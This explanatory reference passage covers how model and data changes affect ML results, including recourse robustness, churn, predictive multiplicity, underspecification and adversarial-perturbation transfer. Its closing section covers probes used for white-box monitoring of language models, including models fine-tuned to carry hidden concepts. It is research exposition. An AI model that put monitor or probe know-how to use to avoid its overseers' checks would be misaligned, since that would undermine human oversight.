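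ROAR, the method of Upadhyay and colleagues, looks for this second, safer kind of advice. It finds the small change in the model's parameters that most undermines the current advice, adjusts the advice to withstand that change, and repeats both steps until the advice stops changing. Adversarial training has a similar structure but searches for the worst change to the input instead of the parameters.

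The team tested ROAR on three pairs of datasets. The first pair was a dataset of about 1,000 German loan applicants and a later version with coding errors corrected. The second covered 2,102 small-business loans in California between 1989 and 2012, and the third covered 649 students at two Portuguese schools. The table shows the share of recommendations that M₂ accepted when both models used logistic regression, with the average cost in brackets. CFE and AR are earlier methods that ignore future changes to the model.

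| Method | Corrected records | Different years | Different schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFE | 54% (1.02) | 31% (3.57) | 29% (8.37) |
| AR | 53% (0.85) | 16% (1.50) | 43% (5.29) |
| ROAR | 94% (3.13) | 98% (3.14) | 67% (10.88) |

M₁ had accepted at least 98% of the recommendations in every cell, so testing only on M₁ would have made the three methods look equally reliable. Following ROAR's advice usually took more effort, though on the loans from different years it took about as much as following CFE's. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) raises this effort as a concern with methods of this kind, because they assume that the worst permitted shift will happen whatever advice the applicant receives.

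M₂'s acceptance rate has the same weakness as a raw transfer rate. When the model was a neural network, a version of AR gave the German applicants advice that M₁ accepted 16% of the time and M₂ accepted 31% of the time. At least 15% of the recommendations must therefore have failed on M₁ and succeeded on M₂, so the 31% can't be the share of working advice that still worked on M₂. The rate also includes any people whom M₂ would have approved without a change to their application.

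Retraining can change a model even when the distribution of the data stays the same. Jiang and colleagues list studies in which researchers retrained models on different portions of the original data or from different starting weights. To isolate the effect of a shift in the data, an experimenter would also have to train a model on a fresh sample of the old data. Upadhyay and colleagues provide other evidence that the shift matters, using synthetic data in which they moved or spread out one class. The share of advice that still worked fell as the shift grew.

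The shift in the data and the shift in the model are easy to confuse because one causes the other. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an earlier preprint by Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju under a title about "the impact of distribution shifts", while *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) cites the same preprint under a title about "data and model shifts".

### "Model changes" and "input changes"

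Jiang and colleagues divide research on robust counterfactual explanations into four categories. Their "model changes" category matches one of the two kinds of change in this report, but "input changes" does not match the other, despite its name.

| Category | What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | The model, usually through retraining | The altered application still succeeds |
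| Model multiplicity | The model, to another of similar accuracy | The altered application still succeeds |
| Noisy execution | The altered application, slightly | It still succeeds |
| Input changes | The original application, slightly | The advice |

Suppose two applicants earn £50,000 and £50,100 and are otherwise identical. One receives advice from the model to earn more, and the other to choose a shorter loan. Both pieces of advice may work, yet the method fails the test for input changes because similar people received different advice. The test requires consistency, which Jiang and colleagues connect with fairness.

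Noisy execution, where the applicant follows the advice imprecisely, is the closer counterpart to a model change. Someone told to earn £55,000 might earn £55,100, and the same model has to assess this slightly different application. Jiang and colleagues cite a study showing that, at least for linear models, robustness to model changes and robustness to noisy execution are in general independent. Advice that is robust to one therefore needs to be tested separately for the other.

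The distinction between "model changes" and "model multiplicity" depends on why there is a second model. Researchers studying model changes usually assume a small update with the same architecture, often after a shift in the data, while those studying multiplicity assume no shift and allow any type of model. The measurement is nearly the same, since both groups give the altered application to another model.

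*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) uses one definition of robustness for several causes of model change. An explanation is δ-robust if a model drawn at random from a set of permitted changed models has a probability of at least δ of giving it the same classification as the original model. The permitted changes can include a new random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training), slightly different training data or new hyperparameters. As with Yao and colleagues' population of models, the guarantee is only as relevant as the set of permitted models.

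### Model drift

Engineers who monitor deployed systems often use "model drift" to mean that a model's performance gradually gets worse because its inputs have changed or, as in a concept shift, because the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. The model itself stays the same and the data change, which is the reverse of a model shift in recourse research.

A change in the data can lead to a change in the model. In a recession, people who would once have repaid their loans may default, so a bank's unchanged model makes more mistakes, which is called model drift. If the bank responds by retraining the model, this is a model shift.

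Only retraining affects the applicant who was told to earn £55,000. As long as the bank keeps its old model, that model will still approve the altered application, even if drift has made approval a bad decision for the bank. To tell whether old advice is still valid, someone who reads "the model has drifted" therefore needs to know whether the parameters have changed.

### Churn

A new model can also change its answers on data that have not moved at all. Prediction churn is the share of inputs on which the old model f and the new model g disagree:

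Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)].

The formula for churn resembles the fooling rate of a universal perturbation, Pr[f(x + r) ≠ f(x)], except that churn compares two models' predictions on the same input rather than one model's predictions on x and x + r.

Suppose two versions of a model answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 890 | 30 |
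| Old model wrong | 50 | 30 |

Accuracy rises from 92% to 94%, while churn is 8%. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate*, call changes that cancel out "unnecessary churn". Here, 30 of the new model's 50 gains offset its 30 losses, so 60 of the 80 changed answers have no net effect on accuracy. With these two accuracies, churn could have been anywhere from 2%, if the old model had also made every error the new model makes, to 14%, if the models had no errors in common.

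Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, use "predictive churn" more narrowly, for new errors on inputs that the old model got right. The example has 30 of these, so its churn is 3% by this definition and 8% by the broad one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a study of updates to language models, calls these errors "negative flips" and divides their number by the number of inputs the old model got right, which gives a rate of 30 out of 920, or about 3.3%.

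The narrow measure is more useful to people whose work depended on the old answers being right. The broad measure also counts improvements, but a company can compute it on its customers' data without labels.

### Predictive multiplicity

Churn compares two models, while predictive multiplicity concerns all the models a developer could reasonably have chosen. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, start with a baseline model h₀ and consider every model of the same type whose error rate on the training data is at most ε higher. They define two measures over this set.

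Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced h₀ with one other model from the set. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set gives a different prediction from h₀. Ambiguity is usually larger, because different models can differ from h₀ on different people.

Their smallest example has two yes-or-no features and 100 cases, 25 for each combination of features. The correct answer is "yes" when exactly one feature is present and "no" otherwise. No linear model can get all four groups right, but four different linear models each get three right, so each has an error rate of 25%. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. For every case, one of the four models is wrong and the other three are right, so ambiguity is 100%.

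Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy can't exceed ε plus twice the baseline's error rate, so more accurate models can disagree on fewer predictions. In this example, with ε at zero, the limit is also 50%.

They then measured multiplicity on eight real datasets about people in the US criminal justice system. One task was to predict from 5,380 records whether a person would be arrested again. The best linear model had an error rate of 32.7% on the training data. Among linear models with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%, so the predictions for 44% of these people depended on which of these models the developer chose.

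This comparison uses the same records and labels throughout, so the data doesn't change. The model behind the 17% figure disagreed with the baseline on 16.8% of the training data and 15.1% of the test data, so the disagreement isn't confined to the training records.

The results depended heavily on how the team searched for rival models. When they fitted 1,100 logistic regression models with different penalties, ambiguity was only 10% and discrepancy 7%. They found the higher figures by using optimisation to search for disagreement directly. Transfer rates similarly depend on the attack method.

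Conflicting predictions can also affect some groups more than others. On a related dataset about arrests for violent crime, models within one percentage point of the best gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of Caucasians.

Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, connect multiplicity with churn. They treat near-optimal models as candidates to replace the current one and study how much churn to expect. Discrepancy is the churn caused by the most disruptive replacement, so a typical update should change fewer answers.

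### Underspecification

Models that agree fairly well on ordinary data may behave very differently on new kinds of data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The developer can't distinguish these models with the ordinary test, so which one they get depends on chance.

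The team trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Their average accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A developer who picked one of these networks by its accuracy on ordinary images would have learned almost nothing about how it handles pixelated ones.

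They also measured how often pairs of networks disagreed. The rate was 16.0% on ImageNet and 50.9% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. Part of this increase comes from the choice of classes, because disagreement was 24.5% on the ImageNet images from classes that also appear in ObjectNet. Lower accuracy also allows more disagreement. Two networks that are each right 75.9% of the time can disagree on at most 48.2% of images, but average accuracy on ObjectNet was 25.9%, so two networks with that accuracy could disagree on every image.

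A high rate of disagreement therefore doesn't prove that some networks are better at ObjectNet than others. To test this, D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread of the 50 accuracies with the spread expected if errors fell on the networks at random. The spread on ImageNet was consistent with chance (p = 0.203), while the spread on ObjectNet was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.002). Some networks did seem to be consistently better on ObjectNet, though the standard deviation of the accuracies there was only about 0.2 points.

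Another experiment closely resembles the two-camera example at the start of this reference. Researchers fine-tuned ten networks to detect an eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights. The networks' performance differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, even after the researchers allowed for the smaller number of images from that camera (p = 0.007).

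D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between training and use. If a misleading clue, such as ink that doctors drew around suspicious moles, helps predict the right answer in the training data, every network trained on that data should learn to use the clue and fail in much the same way without it. With underspecification, some networks trained on identical data fail and others don't. The effect of the new data then depends on the model, so testing a single model can't reveal this variation.

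### One name for two changes in cross-domain attacks

Some attack experiments change both the images and the models. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained networks called generators, which take an image and return a slightly altered version designed to mislead a fixed surrogate model. They then tested the trained generators on different images and against different models. Naseer and colleagues call a generator a "universal" function, but it does not produce a universal perturbation in the 2016 sense, because it can alter each image differently.

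An experiment of this kind involves four sets of data: the generator's training images, the images it alters in the test, and the training data of the surrogate and target models. "Cross-domain" could refer to a mismatch between almost any two. Naseer and colleagues use the term for generators that trained on paintings, comics or chest X-rays and then altered ImageNet photographs. They also use it for attacks in which the surrogate and target models perform different tasks.

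Their results include a comparison that separates a change of images from a change of model. The surrogate was ResNet-152, trained on ImageNet. The team trained one generator on ImageNet images and another on paintings, then tested both on ImageNet's validation photographs, changing no pixel value by more than 10. The figures are fooling rates.

| Generator's training images | Tested on ResNet-152 (the surrogate) | Tested on VGG-16 |
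|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.02% | 95.40% |
| Paintings | 98.03% | 86.95% |

Training the generator on paintings instead of ImageNet lowered the fooling rate by only 1 point on the surrogate, but by more than 8 points on VGG-16. Moving from the surrogate to VGG-16 lowered the rate by about 4 points for the ImageNet generator and about 11 for the paintings generator. Relative to the ImageNet generator's rate on the surrogate, both changes together lowered the rate by 12 points, more than the 5-point sum of the separate drops.

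This gap may partly reflect the ceiling at 100%. The share of photographs that kept their label doubled on ResNet-152, from about 1% to 2%, and rose by a factor of 2.8 on VGG-16, from 4.6% to 13.05%. Measured as ratios, the two effects of training on paintings are much closer.

The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of images. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the generator trained on ImageNet fooled VGG-16 99.75% of the time but ResNet-152 only 52.64% of the time. A generator trained on comics fooled ResNet-152 more often, 58.18% of the time, so training on a different kind of image does not always weaken transfer.

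In all these tests, both the surrogate and the networks under attack were ImageNet classifiers. Naseer and colleagues also used ChexNet as a surrogate, a network trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. They compared the resulting generators with random noise under the same limit of 10.

| Source of the alteration | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |
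| Generator trained on chest X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 29.00% |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |

The attack still works, but much less well. On ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the X-ray generator did only about 4 points better than noise. The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to about 99% under this limit for perturbations learned from paintings, cartoons or medical images, but rates that high come from attacks whose surrogate was an ImageNet classifier. The closing summary gives a rate of about 88% for the X-ray generator, but at a limit of 32, where random noise alone changed 61% of VGG-19's labels.

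The ChexNet results don't fully separate the two changes. The three generators share a surrogate, so comparing their rows shows the effect of their training images, although the X-ray set was also much smaller, at about 10,000 images compared with 50,000 to 80,000. No generator was trained against ChexNet on ImageNet photographs, so the table can't separate the weakness caused by the medical surrogate from the weakness caused by the unfamiliar images.

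### The crossed experiment

A crossed experiment tests every model on every dataset. With an old and a new version of each, this requires four measurements. The accuracies below are invented.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 95% | 80% |
| New model | 93% | 90% |

Developers often publish only the 95% and the 90%, because they test each version on the data current at the time. A reader who sees this 5-point drop in accuracy will want to know whether the new data or the new model caused it.

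How much of the drop in accuracy we attribute to each change depends on which change we imagine first. If the data change first, accuracy falls by 15 points, from 95% to 80%, and the new model then raises it by 10, to 90%. If the model changes first, accuracy falls by 2 points, from 95% to 93%, and the new data then lower it by another 3. The total drop is 5 points either way, but the new model is a large improvement in the first case and slightly harmful in the second.

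Neither order is the correct one. The new model is better on new data and worse on old data, so "the effect of the new model" has no single value. Statisticians call this an interaction. Its size is the difference between the new model's effect on the new data and its effect on the old data:

(90 − 80) − (93 − 95) = 12 points.

The effect of the data gives the same result, since the old model lost 15 points on the new data and the new model lost only 3. If the interaction were zero, both orders would give the same split.

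Averaging the two orders assigns −9 points to the data and +4 to the model. These figures add up to the total change, but neither matches a change measured for either model or on either dataset. They also obscure that the new model is slightly worse on the old data, which matters to any customer whose data haven't changed.

The useful comparison depends on the decision. A company that already has the new kind of data should compare 80% with 90%, and will probably switch to the new model. A customer who still has the old kind of data should compare 95% with 93%, and may prefer to keep the old model. The difference between 95% and 90% doesn't help with either decision.

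A report should therefore give all four accuracies and the number of examples used to measure them. Both models need to be tested on the same examples, and neither may have been trained on any of them. This is easy to get wrong with the old data, because developers often add an old test set to the next model's training data. If the report also includes each model's individual answers, readers can work out churn, which the accuracies alone don't determine. On the old data, the accuracies of 95% and 93% are compatible with any churn from 2% to 12% if each question has two possible answers.

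Chance can affect the cells through the choice of test examples and through random choices in training. With 1,000 examples in each dataset and independent results, the standard error of the 12-point interaction would be about 1.9 points, but that covers only the choice of test examples. Two of D'Amour and colleagues' networks could easily differ by 3 points on pixelated images even though only their random seeds differed. To attribute a gap of that size to a new training method, developers would have to train several models with each method.

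Sometimes a company can't fill a cell because it has deleted its old data or lost access to the old model. With the other three cells, it can still measure the two changes in one order. If the old data are gone but the old model remains, for example, the recorded 95% and the new results of 80% and 90% show a fall of 15 points when the data change, then a rise of 10 when the model changes. With only the 95% and the 90%, the company would have to guess how much of the difference came from the data and how much from the model.

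### Crossed tests of a model's internal activations

Since 2025, the same problem has come up in several studies that use probes on language models. A probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. A probe can predict, for example, whether the model's answer will be correct. The text, the model, or both can differ from those used to train the probe.

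*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) changes only the data. For each language model, the researchers trained a probe on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on another without retraining. Probes trained on the easier set, GSM8K, did almost as well on the harder OlympiadBench as probes trained on OlympiadBench itself. The gap was slightly larger when probes trained on OlympiadBench were tested on GSM8K. The researchers call this "transfer", although they tested each probe only on the model it was trained for.

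*Reasoning Theater* (2026) tests the same change of dataset on two models. It trains probes on the models' activations for one collection of four-choice questions, then tests them on a harder collection. The probe for DeepSeek-R1 was 67.77% accurate on the harder collection, and the probe for GPT-OSS 50.74%. The 17-point gap does not measure transfer between the models, because each had its own probe.

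Moving a probe between models is harder than moving an image. Image classifiers all receive pixels in an agreed order, but the thousandth number in one language model's activations has no fixed relation to the thousandth number in another's. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations are the same size. On trivia questions, probes moved directly from one model to the other averaged an AUROC of 48.0, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Probes used on the model they were trained on averaged 96.6.

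The information was nevertheless present in both models. When the researchers described activations by their relation to 300 reference points, or anchors, the average across models rose to 94.0. The direct test therefore failed mostly because the models' coordinates differed. Poor probe transfer is weak evidence that two models represent different things unless someone has first translated between them.

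Whether transfer succeeds can also depend on the subject matter. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moves probes from a small language model to a larger one on eight datasets. The transferred probes worked reasonably well on most of the datasets, but not on those for computer code and language identification, where they had to be retrained on the larger model's activations. An average over the eight datasets would have hidden this interaction between model and data.

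*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) comes closest to a full crossing of data and model changes. The researchers fine-tuned models to have one of five hidden concepts each, using two training protocols at two strengths, and recorded activations under four kinds of prompt, which gave 16 combinations. They trained a probe on each combination and tested it on the other 15. The probes could often detect the concept across different prompts and training conditions.

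Of the 15 tests for each probe, 3 change only the prompt, 3 change only the fine-tuning, and 9 change both. A single average over all 15 would mostly reflect the tests in which both the data and the model change. Averaging each group separately would show which change the probes handle better.
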